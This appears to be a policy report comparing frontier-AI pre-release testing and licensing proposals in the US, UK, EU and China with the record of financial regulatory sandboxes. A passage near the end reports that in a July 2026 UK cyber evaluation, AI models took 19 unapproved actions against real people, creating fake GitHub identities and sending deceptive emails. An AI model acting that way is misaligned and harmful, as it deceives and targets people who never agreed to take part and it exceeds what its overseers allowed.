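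The critics have the better argument about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to launch, waited, and went ahead only after officials approved. The case is weaker that every frontier model now needs permission. Officials are publicly known to have held back models from two developers, in both cases in June, before the framework existed. Developers have released several stronger models since then, and the public record doesn't show whether the government informally cleared each one or had no objection.

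Even if this is licensing, developers lack the protections a licensing law would usually give them: published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these when it agreed to wait. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that a secret process invites abuse. For example, officials could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

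### Britain without a law and China with a compulsory filing

The UK institute has no statutory power to demand documents, test a model or delay a release. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek appropriate legislation, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a bill in 2025 to create an AI regulator, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

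A British law would be most useful against a company that sells models in Britain but refuses to have them tested, because Parliament could make testing a condition of selling to British customers. Parliament would have much more trouble getting access to an unreleased model on American computers, particularly if the US government had told the developer to keep it there. Britain would still have to negotiate with the US government, which can block access.

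China requires approval for many public AI services before launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and an official filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Research and internal company use are exempt.

A company first tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves before the national regulator makes the final decision. They can also ask where the training data came from and how the company labelled it, and the company has to cooperate with inspections. A company that fails can change the model and try again.

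According to a 2024 Chinese technical document that later became the basis for a national standard, the company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. It must show that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable, and that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

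These tests mostly assess what a model says. A chatbot could pass them and still be very good at finding software flaws, so they are a poor substitute for the dangerous-capability tests that the British and American bodies run. The Chinese tests also apply to services offered to the public in China, whereas anyone abroad can run a Chinese open-weight model without the company's filters.

The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, cites China's system as a warning. It argues that if a government can keep a developer from earning revenue, officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety. The Chinese rules show that a testing requirement can easily extend to political speech. A law that limited officials to cyber, biological and chemical risks would reduce that danger, but only if courts could enforce the limits.

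### What American states require instead

State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws gives state officials a right to test an unreleased model, so they depend on the companies' own tests and, in Illinois, on the auditors.

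### Three federal bills compared

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

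| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Whatever approval requires | Published frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Access for testing | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers | Private verifiers at the largest developers |
| Changes | Binding safety standards; possible limits on growth in capabilities | Possible through the approval process | No binding federal safety standards |
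| Blocking | Commerce Secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | Temporary emergency orders |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays releases. A developer can launch under FRONTIER unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes, so understaffing may instead let a dangerous model through.

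The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how emergency orders would work in the July version of FRONTIER. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

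The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

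The July version would also make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Future administrations could no longer use export law for that purpose, as the current one did in June. This would give developers a clear procedure but prevent the government from acting on weaker evidence than the orders require.

SAFE AI has the strongest testing power. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the public or the company's own staff use them. It could also limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let the US center forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but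 most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start. In the past 18 months, models went from failing the UK institute's simpler simulated network attacks to completing its hardest one.

Staffing is another problem. Placing six evaluators inside each of six developers, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take 36 people, more than the whole US center could afford in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar point about a different proposal, arguing that a testing requirement binds only as far as the center can keep up with releases. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors.

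None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the July version of FRONTIER would have on catastrophic risks. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that combined a power to block models with limits on state laws. A narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Its sponsors argue that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu).

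SAFE AI is the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Whether compulsion would damage cooperation

Legal powers could make testing more widespread but less revealing, because much of the help that makes a test good is hard to require by law. OpenAI gave British testers the reasoning of its safety classifiers, and it advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from a model. If the same testers could fine the company or stop its release, its lawyers might tell staff to answer only what the law required. Engineers might stop mentioning problems they only half understood, and the company might run fewer internal tests, because it would have to hand over the results.

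A law can specify most of the things that testers now have to bargain for, including a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning, enough queries and a minimum number of weeks. It would also make rivals wait just as long, so a developer that allows thorough testing would not fall behind one that refuses. The cooperation that compulsion might damage is already unreliable. Meta did not take part for years, and Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it.

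In 2026, after the export controls, Anthropic let the US center test its safeguards and promised to work with the government on releases. OpenAI kept giving the UK institute early access. Coercion by one government therefore did not end cooperation with testers in general. This is weak evidence against the objection, because companies facing a sudden threat may cooperate for a few months and become more guarded later. Outsiders also can't see whether engineers have become less frank.

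The EU could provide better evidence, since its testers now have legal powers and developers have had time to prepare. The objection will look stronger if the AI Office gets only documents and ordinary API access while the UK institute continues to get informal help and model versions with safeguards off, and weaker if both get similar access. Developers might still favour the UK institute for its skill, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of compulsion.

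The law could reduce the damage by having one body test models and discuss problems with developers, and another decide on fines and restrictions. American air accident investigation works somewhat like this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates but cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in damages suits. The law could similarly limit how others use a testing body's findings, with an exception for imminent danger so that testers who find a serious risk can tell the people who could stop the release.

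Some developers say they accept legal compulsion in principle. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers in October was much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's general support is therefore weak evidence of which powers it would accept.

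Legally requiring developers to give access would probably make the most cooperative ones somewhat less open, but it would give testers basic access at the reluctant ones. The benefit seems larger than the loss, because a single untested model could do serious harm however frank other developers are. But a legal right of access is useful only if the testing body has enough skilled staff to use it, and developers would soon notice if testers could not tell a complete answer from an evasive one.

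## How financial regulatory sandboxes were staffed and who used them

Financial regulators can usually keep a new product off the market, because a firm needs a licence before it can handle customers' money. That gives firms a strong reason to talk to regulators. Even so, many regulatory sandboxes have been short of skilled staff, and some have attracted hardly any firms.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox is the best documented. Until it opened, a start-up with an unusual product needed a full licence before it could test whether customers would buy the product. The authority's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report to the Treasury, also argued that regulatory uncertainty made it harder for such firms to raise money.

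### One cohort through the British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority opened applications to its regulatory sandbox in June 2016 and admitted the first group of firms, or cohort, that November. It planned two six-month test periods a year. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how the process worked for the first two cohorts.

An applicant had to meet five criteria. It had to offer or support financial services in the UK, with a genuinely new product that was likely to benefit consumers. It also had to be ready to start a sandbox test and to need one, which excluded firms that could simply apply for a licence or ask the regulator a question.

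Each firm accepted into the sandbox got a case officer, who helped it design the test and brought in specialists from elsewhere in the Authority. Most of the start-ups also needed permission to trade. The Authority usually gave them a restricted authorisation, a licence that covered only the activities and the number of transactions in the test plan. Firms still had to meet the conditions for a licence, scaled down to the size of the test. The Authority could also waive a rule, give a firm individual guidance or promise in writing not to take enforcement action.

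Every firm needed an exit plan so that it could stop at any point with little harm to customers. Other safeguards depended on the product. One firm promised that if it didn't sell a customer's home within 90 days, it would lend the customer 95 percent of the home's value, interest-free. The Authority made the firm hold enough extra capital to fund those loans. Another firm, which tested automated financial advice, sent customers their reports immediately but told them not to act until a qualified adviser had checked the advice.

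The firms then sold their products to real customers. One sent money from Britain to South Africa using a digital currency, and every transfer arrived within an hour. Another attracted so few customers that it used its exit plan and ended the test.

At the end, each firm wrote a report on its results and next steps. It could then seek a full licence, change the product or give up. Three quarters of the firms admitted to the first cohort completed their tests. About 90 percent of those, or roughly two thirds of the firms admitted, were moving towards a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested had changed their business model significantly. These are the Authority's figures for its own scheme, and some of the planned launches may never have happened.

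### Where staff time goes

Much of the work comes before any test. The Authority received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50. Nine of the 50 firms never started testing, some because they could not sign up a necessary business partner. Staff therefore handled three to four applications for every test.

Sandbox firms were often harder to license than ordinary firms because their businesses did not fit familiar models. Staff also reviewed each firm's technology and its defences against hackers. During the tests, staff dealt with problems they could not solve themselves. Some banks refused to open accounts for sandbox firms, particularly firms that used digital currencies. One firm could not connect its software to enough banks before its test period ended. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the minimum requirements for an insurer, even for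 a small trial.

The Bank of Sierra Leone had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. Its team took far longer than expected to assess applications and test plans because each firm needed so much individual attention, according to *How to Build a Regulatory Sandbox* (Jeník and Duff, 2020), a guide for policymakers.

Setting up a sandbox also takes senior people's time. The UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019) describes one developing country that had spent 18 months on the design. (The working group advises the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for financial inclusion, and CCAF is a research centre at Cambridge University.) In that time, 10 to 15 senior managers had each spent about six days on internal consultation, and around 18 staff had attended a three-day workshop. That adds up to 114 to 144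 working days, or more than half a year of one person's time, not counting the team that wrote the rules.

Many firms that contact a sandbox do not need it. In Singapore, most of the financial regulator's sandbox work was explaining existing rules. The regulator gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox, and 40 of them applied. About 30 of those applicants later withdrew or learned that they could go ahead without a sandbox test.

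### What surveys found about staff and cost

The main survey of sandbox operators is the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership based at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people. The two organizations approached 62 financial regulators between February and April 2019 and got 31 replies, 27 of them complete, from 28 countries. The questions covered sandboxes and other schemes, such as advice offices, for new financial products.

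Staff numbers ranged from 1 to 25 full-time employees, according to CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*. About three quarters of the regulators used existing staff instead of hiring. Reported costs ran from $25,000 to more than $1 million. CGAP suggests that some regulators included salaries and others did not, which must explain much of the difference, since $25,000 would not pay for one specialist in most rich countries. CGAP also doesn't say what period the costs cover, so they are a poor basis for an annual budget.

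The survey found that the regulators with the largest budgets and teams accepted the most applications. CGAP takes this as a sign that sandboxes need a lot of resources to meet demand. But regulators may also have enlarged their teams because they had many applicants.

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which covers 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, adds some individual cases. The figures for Sierra Leone and the two unnamed regulators in the table below come from the UN working group's report.

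| Regulator | Staff |
|---|---|
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Nearly 100 working on financial technology, not all on the sandbox |
| Unnamed regulator in a rich country | Equivalent of 10 full-time |
| Reserve Bank of India | 4 to 5 |
| Bank of Sierra Leone | 3 full-time, plus support from other departments |
| Another unnamed regulator | 1 full-time |

According to the working group, one regulator achieved little because it had only one employee. Jeník and Duff think three to five people are enough in most cases, but only if other departments lend their experts. They also found that sandbox teams often consist of junior staff who are willing to experiment but lack deep technical knowledge.

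The World Bank describes two common ways to staff a sandbox. Some regulators set up a dedicated unit, while others keep a very small permanent team and borrow specialists when an application needs them. In a separate survey by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, 64 percent of regulators had a dedicated team and another 8 percent were building one. Borrowing specialists costs less than running a dedicated unit, but it takes people away from supervising existing banks and insurers. A few regulators have paid an outside company to run the whole sandbox, which is also expensive.

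### The case for cheaper tools

The UN working group's report is the best-known warning about the resources sandboxes require. Its researchers interviewed more than 40 regulators and other experts in over 20 countries. Almost two thirds of the regulators said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Applications soon overwhelmed one team in an emerging economy. The working group worried that a sandbox could distract a small regulator from more basic reforms, such as simpler licences for low-risk firms, that would help the whole market rather than just the few firms in the sandbox.

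The report recommends considering an innovation office first. This team answers firms' questions about the rules and learns from them about new products, and it can start with two or three people. A market study in Kenya found that such an office, or even a hotline, would answer many of start-ups' questions.

To support this advice, the working group compared how many firms each tool had reached. Sandboxes around the world had supported about 100 firms, while the British innovation office alone had worked with more than 600 and the Dutch one with about 600. The sandbox figure is probably too low. APPG on FinTech (2018), from a group of British parliamentarians, counts 89 firms accepted in Britain alone by October 2018. In the CGAP and World Bank survey a few months later, 20 regulators reported accepting 200 of 522 sandbox applications. Their innovation offices had accepted 1,390 of 1,889.

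Even with better figures, the comparison favours innovation offices too much, because a firm that asks one question counts the same as one whose product the regulator supervises for six months. An innovation office also cannot show how customers will behave or whether a new technology works in practice.

Jeník and Duff therefore suggest using a sandbox only for questions that need live evidence. Their example is Upstart, an American lender whose machine learning model judged borrowers partly on their education and work history. US regulators feared that the model would discriminate by race, sex or age, and they could not find out by reading about it. In the test, the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 percent lower, and the regulator found no discrimination in approvals.

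Morocco's central bank studied the idea of a sandbox and decided against it. Most of the firms that had approached it could operate under existing rules. Others needed a change in the banking law, which would be slow and uncertain, so a firm might pass a test and still be unable to launch. Instead, the bank set up a single contact point for firms and an internal innovation laboratory.

### How many firms took part

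Demand for the British sandbox stayed strong. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, counted 375 applications and 118 acceptances in the first five cohorts, up to April 2019. The Authority accepted 34 percent of applications to the first two cohorts and 30 percent of applications to the next three. Seven firms took part more than once, so about 111 different firms entered. In a table of sandboxes worldwide, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), an American free-market think tank, puts the British total at 150. Since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time instead of waiting for the next cohort.

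Completed tests are harder to count than acceptances. The Authority's 2017 figure of 41 tests includes some that were still running, and the later totals do not show how many firms finished.

The table compares the British figures with those for some smaller schemes.

| Scheme | Applications | Firms admitted or taking part |
|---|---|---|
| UK, first two cohorts | 146 | 50 |
| UK, first five cohorts | 375 | 118 |
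| Malaysia, by 2019 | 59 | 8 |
| Lithuania's blockchain sandbox, 2020 | 21 | 6 |
| Cross-border pilot by several regulators, 2019 | 40 | 8 |
| Australia's licensing exemption, first year | None needed | 4 |

The cross-border pilot was for firms that wanted to test in several countries at once. It attracted plenty of interest, but having to apply separately to each country's sandbox proved too great an obstacle for firms. Hong Kong solved a similar problem with its own three sandboxes, which covered banking, securities and insurance. The number of firms testing rose significantly after the regulators created a single point of entry to all three.

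### Why Australia's exemption drew so few firms

Australia tried to make joining as easy as possible. From December 2016, an eligible start-up could test certain services without a licence by notifying the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The start-up did not have to apply or wait for approval. According to Wootton's *ASIC regulatory sandbox retains fintech exemptions* (2017), a firm could test for up to 12 months with up to 100 retail customers.

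Only one firm used the exemption in the first seven months, and four had used it after a year. The World Bank blames the scheme's narrow limits. The cap of 100 customers may be too low to show whether a product would sell, and many kinds of product did not qualify.

ASIC commissioner John Price gave other reasons, according to Money Management's *Just five firms using ASIC’s sandbox*. Many firms that approached the regulator did not need the sandbox because they could use another exemption. Firms that held a licence, or belonged to a group that did, could not use the sandbox. In its review of the scheme, ASIC (2017) added that firms outside the sandbox's limits could ask for an individual exemption.

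These explanations lead to different judgements of the scheme. The exemption failed if firms stayed away because the limits were too tight, but the low numbers did little harm if firms simply had better options. The scheme probably cost ASIC little to run, since firms only had to send a notice. A legal scholar quoted by Didenko (2021) lists other possible deterrents, including the duty to tell customers about the test and the risk that the regulator would withdraw the exemption, but does not say which mattered most. The best way to find out would be to survey the firms that stayed out, which nobody appears to have done.

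Didenko also notes that Singapore's sandbox had admitted only twelve participants. The regulator had sent most applicants elsewhere because they did not need a test, so the low number is partly a sign of good screening.

The Australian government replaced the exemption with an "enhanced" sandbox in 2020. It doubled the time limit to 24 months, covered more products and let licensed firms test services that their licences did not yet allow. But entry became harder in one respect, because the regulator now checks whether each proposal is innovative and would bring a net public benefit, according to ASIC's comparison of the two schemes.

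The new scheme has also been independently reviewed. Gilbert + Tobin's *Enhanced regulatory sandbox under review* reports that the Treasury consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 on proposals that included admitting a wider range of firms and creating a clear route from the sandbox to a full licence. According to Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC's regulatory sandbox*, the review found that the sandbox had helped participants, especially start-ups, find out whether their products were viable. This finding covers only firms that joined, so it does not show whether the new scheme fixed the first scheme's low uptake.

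Arizona opened the first state sandbox in the United States in 2018. Firms could test for up to two years without a state licence, but only about ten joined in the first two years. Participation was probably low because Arizona could waive its own rules but not federal ones, and firms that tested there still needed permission to serve customers in other states.

### What firms gained

British participants interviewed for Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) were broadly positive, but they had trouble finding customers to test on and wanted more clarity about what happened at the end. Deloitte also found that firms had applied partly to gain credibility, and that most start-ups had underestimated the work needed to prepare a test. Regulators had also underestimated the work needed to run one.

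Cornelli and colleagues, in a study for the Bank for International Settlements, measured whether the British sandbox helped firms raise money. They used data from early 2014 to mid-2019 from PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, which included 106 of the 118 firms accepted into the sandbox. After removing large companies and firms with missing information, they had 56 left for their main analysis.

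It would be misleading to compare these firms with ordinary start-ups, because the Authority had picked them for having promising products. The researchers instead used the fact that the firms entered at different times. They compared the change in fundraising when a firm entered with the change over the same period at firms that would enter later. All of these firms were good enough for the Authority to accept, so differences in quality should matter less. In simplified form, the calculation is:

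funding = β × (1 after entry, 0 before) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected all firms, such as an investment boom. β is the estimated effect of entering the sandbox after these adjustments.

Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, or $700,000 by the study's estimate, based on an average deal of $4.7 million. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half over the average of 6.1 percent. The effect was strongest in the first year.

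The increase of half in the chance of raising money is a more reliable result than the percentage change in the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the percentage change in the amount, unlike the change in the chance of raising money, depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars, thousands or millions.

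The sandbox's effect was larger for small and young firms, and for investors who were foreign or new to the firm. Investors know least in these cases, which suggests that the sandbox might help by letting them learn from a regulator's decision to accept a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed less of the case officer's advice.

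The sandbox may appear to help firms raise money more than it does, for two reasons. A firm might apply when its product is ready and it would have attracted investors anyway. It might also delay raising money until it could tell investors that the Authority had accepted it. The researchers found few differences between early and late cohorts in firms' age, location and other visible characteristics, but they could not observe how ready each product was.

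They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that had never entered, and again found an increase in funding of about 15 percent. By early 2022, 75 percent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 percent of the others. The difference in survival is weaker evidence than the funding results because survival, unlike fundraising, can't be compared before and after a firm enters. The Authority may have chosen stronger firms. A comparison with the firms it narrowly rejected would be more convincing, but the Authority does not publish their names.

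### A more sceptical study

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They considered whether sandbox firms might do well because the selection process picks better firms or because taking part improves them. If selection is the cause, sandbox firms should outperform similar firms but show no particular improvement after entry.

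Researchers matched each sandbox start-up with one firm from the same industry and founding year, and compared the two groups for three years before and after the start-up entered the sandbox. The sandbox firms were larger and raised more money than their matches, but the researchers found no significant improvement in fundraising or in the firms' accounts after entry.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their fundraising sample, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also took their comparison firms from a database of high-growth companies, which a firm could enter by attracting investment, so some of those firms had already succeeded at what the study was measuring. But the first study also had a small sample, with 56 firms, and its result depends on firms not timing their applications. Given both studies,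 the Authority probably chose promising firms, and acceptance probably helped at least some of them find investors sooner. It is uncertain whether six months of supervised testing made the firms any better.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and existing ones raised more money. Competitors may have copied what the regulator had accepted. For example, once the Authority had agreed that investors on one crowdfunding site could prove their knowledge through an online quiz, other sites could expect to be allowed to do the same. If this explanation is right, a sandbox with a hundred firms could help many more. However, entrepreneurs may have been more likely to apply if their industry was already about to grow, and the study covers only about 20 industries.

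### What regulators learned

Regulators often justify sandboxes by what they learn from them. In the CGAP and World Bank survey, 11 of 24 regulators said their innovation schemes had led to a change in the rules. In Malaysia, for example, the law required companies to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open accounts online, especially for people in rural areas. WorldRemit, a money-transfer company, used the sandbox to test remote checks, including photographs customers took of themselves. The central bank was satisfied with the results and changed the rule for all money-transfer companies.

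Thailand's central bank used its sandbox to develop a common standard for QR code payments. It admitted eight financial institutions in 2017, and five left with approval to offer the service to the public. More than 3.7 million merchants later accepted QR code payments, compared with 140,000 that took cards. The sandbox was only part of the reason, because the codes could use Thailand's existing national payment system.

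In both countries the regulator knew which rule or standard it wanted to settle. It is harder to show what a regulator has learned from a general sandbox, where each firm brings a different product. CGAP found little quantitative evidence that sandboxes had caused substantial changes in regulation, but noted that sandboxes might inform a change already under way.

### The Authority's schemes for testing AI

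In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority and the City of London opened a Digital Sandbox, where firms could develop products using synthetic data. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 28 firms in the sandbox's first cohort, which lasted 11 weeks. The firms had no real customers in the sandbox, so they needed no relief from the rules.

The Authority expanded this idea in 2025 with the Supercharged Sandbox, which adds computing power and AI software from the chip company Nvidia. It is meant for firms that are still finding out whether their idea for using AI works. Small firms in particular may lack the data and computers to do this themselves.

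The Authority's other new scheme, AI Live Testing, is for firms that are almost ready to use an AI system with real customers. The regulator's staff and an outside technical company, Advai, help them work out how to test the system and what could go wrong. The first participants, in late 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. These banks already have licences, so they presumably joined for the advice, whereas most users of the original sandbox were start-ups that also needed permission to trade.

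Using Advai helps the Authority make up for its shortage of specialists, though it still needs staff who can judge the company's advice. Both schemes are about how financial firms use AI, and neither tests what a frontier model can do. No independent study of either scheme's results appears to exist yet.

### Which lessons the evidence supports

The best-supported lesson is that regulators underestimate how much work a sandbox takes. Regulators in rich and poor countries reported this independently, and they had little reason to exaggerate their own poor planning. There is also good evidence that much of the extra work comes from applications and questions, so a team just large enough to supervise the expected tests will be too small.

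Regulators should also check demand before launching a sandbox. According to the UN working group, about a quarter launched one without first assessing whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted it. Some may have mainly wanted to keep up with other countries. Hardly any firms joined Australia's first scheme, even though they only had to send a notice.

The advice to start with an innovation office is sensible but less well tested. It is based on interviews and counts of firms, and no study has compared similar countries that chose different tools. The case for an innovation office is strongest where most firms only want to know which rules apply to them, as in Singapore.

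Sandboxes may well bring products to market faster, as people often say, since participants reported that advice from case officers had saved them time, but nobody has measured the saving. When the Authority made this claim after its first year, it gave figures for completed tests, licences and planned launches. It did not compare how long similar products took inside and outside the sandbox.

The evidence for wider benefits is even weaker. The Authority created its sandbox to increase competition, and said in 2017 that it was too early to judge whether it had. In 2020, the World Bank found that policymakers had mixed views on whether sandboxes increase competition, and pointed out that a sandbox can give the firms inside it an unfair advantage. It found little evidence that sandboxes designed to help poor people get financial services did so better than general ones. It reported that no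 country had recorded a customer complaint against a sandbox firm. This is mildly reassuring, but most tests were small and short, and customers may have complained to firms without regulators hearing about it.

By 2020 the World Bank had counted 29 sandboxes in civil-law countries, 23 in common-law countries and 20 in countries with mixed systems, and no legal system had produced clearly better results. Some experts had expected sandboxes to suit common-law countries such as Britain, because their regulators tend to have more freedom to interpret the rules. Whether the regulator could let a firm continue after a successful test mattered more than the legal system. Jeník and Duff advise regulators to settle this before they open a sandbox, because a firm that passes its test and then waits years for a new law has gained very little.

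## Which sandbox lessons carry over to model testing

A start-up usually enters a financial sandbox to get permission to trade, but a frontier developer can normally release a model in Britain or the United States without permission. The table compares the British financial sandbox with voluntary testing by the UK institute and the US center.

| Condition | Financial sandbox | Voluntary model testing |
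|---|---|---|
| What the public body can offer | Permission to trade, waivers, advice, credibility | Advice, classified expertise, credibility |
| What it can withhold | The licence | Only its help, though other parts of government may be able to block a model |
| Who applies | Mostly start-ups | Often nobody; officials approach developers |
| Number of firms | 118 acceptances in about three years | Six large American developers |
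| Size and wealth | Mostly far smaller than the regulator | Far richer than the testing body |
| Who holds the information | The firm knows the product, the regulator knows the rules | The developer knows the model, the testers know some of the threats |
| Who owns the thing tested | The firm, which also runs it | The developer, but testers have to use it themselves |
| Time pressure | Six months, planned in advance | Often days or weeks before a launch |
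| Harm if a test fails | A limited number of customers lose money | A model harms outsiders, or a dangerous model looks safe |

Frontier developers have far more money than the firms that enter sandboxes. The average investment deal for a British sandbox firm was $4.7 million, while a developer with $5 billion in revenue takes in over 300 times the US center's 2026 budget of about $15 million. Such a company can buy most kinds of advice, so a testing body has to offer something it can't buy. Each developer's participation also matters more, because a sandbox that loses one applicant can take another, but if one of six frontier developers refuses testing, the testing body misses a sixth of the field.

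Many sandbox applicants wanted to know which rules applied to them, and the regulator could tell them. In model testing, officials need to learn the most, and the developer decides how much to reveal. Testers also have to use the model themselves, sometimes in a version that no customer will get, whereas a financial regulator can learn a lot from a firm's transaction records.

A sandbox can limit the damage from a bad product by capping the number of customers and making the firm hold money to compensate them. Nobody can cap the number of people affected by a model that gets out of its test. Nolan reports that in the British cyber evaluation that went wrong in July 2026, models took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent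 deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards, but the people the models targeted had not agreed to take part in a trial.

### What permission is worth

A sandbox makes it easier for a firm to get authorisation that it needs anyway. Testing gives a frontier developer no right it didn't already have, so other benefits have to outweigh the drawbacks of taking part.

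A start-up should join a sandbox if the public body's advice, the credibility that comes with taking part, and the permission it gets are together worth more than the cost of taking part. For a firm with no other way to launch, the permission may be worth as much as the whole business. Firms that could use another exemption, like many of those that approached the Australian regulator, had little reason to join because the permission was worth almost nothing to them.

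V is zero for a frontier developer that doesn't need permission. If the government can block releases, however, the developer should also consider whether testing makes a block less likely. It should then take part if

b + (pᵤ − pₜ)L > c

where L is the loss from a block, pᵤ is the chance of a block if the developer refuses testing, and pₜ is the chance if it accepts. Only the difference between the two chances matters. If officials are just as likely to block a tested model as an untested one, the threat gives developers no reason to accept testing.

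Suppose testing costs a developer seven days' sales and the testers' help is worth two, for a net cost of five. Suppose also that a block would cost 18 days' sales, since the Commerce Department took 18 days to lift its restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026. Testing then pays only if it lowers the chance of a block by more than 5 ÷ 18, or about 28 percentage points. If a block also drove customers away for good, it would cost more, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

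This predicts that few developers will volunteer where officials have little useful advice and cannot block a release. It also predicts that more will volunteer once officials can block releases, provided that testing offers some protection.

### The American record before and after June 2026

Many developers volunteered before the US government had blocked anything. By May 2026, five of the six large American developers had agreements with the US center. Herald Business, citing a New York Times report, says all five had submitted their latest models to it. The UK institute had no power to block a release either, but got early access to several major models. These companies must have thought the help and credibility were worth the trouble, or feared stricter rules if they refused. Fear of compulsory clearance probably played some part in the May agreements.

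When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models on June 12, only Meta had yet to join. Less than two weeks later, Meta said it hoped to sign. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Meta's heavy investment gave it reasons to keep its newest designs secret, and that it had so far faced pressure but no penalty. Meta's change of position fits the prediction. But officials were also pressing the company directly, so the effect of the export controls is hard to separate from the effect of being the last holdout.

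An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its June release, which led to the export controls. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), an article by a law firm. Later that month, after the government had shown how quickly it could act, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

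The two cases are hard to compare directly because OpenAI got a milder request and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Still, they suggest that the power to block a model has more effect on how much delay developers accept than on whether they give testers access.

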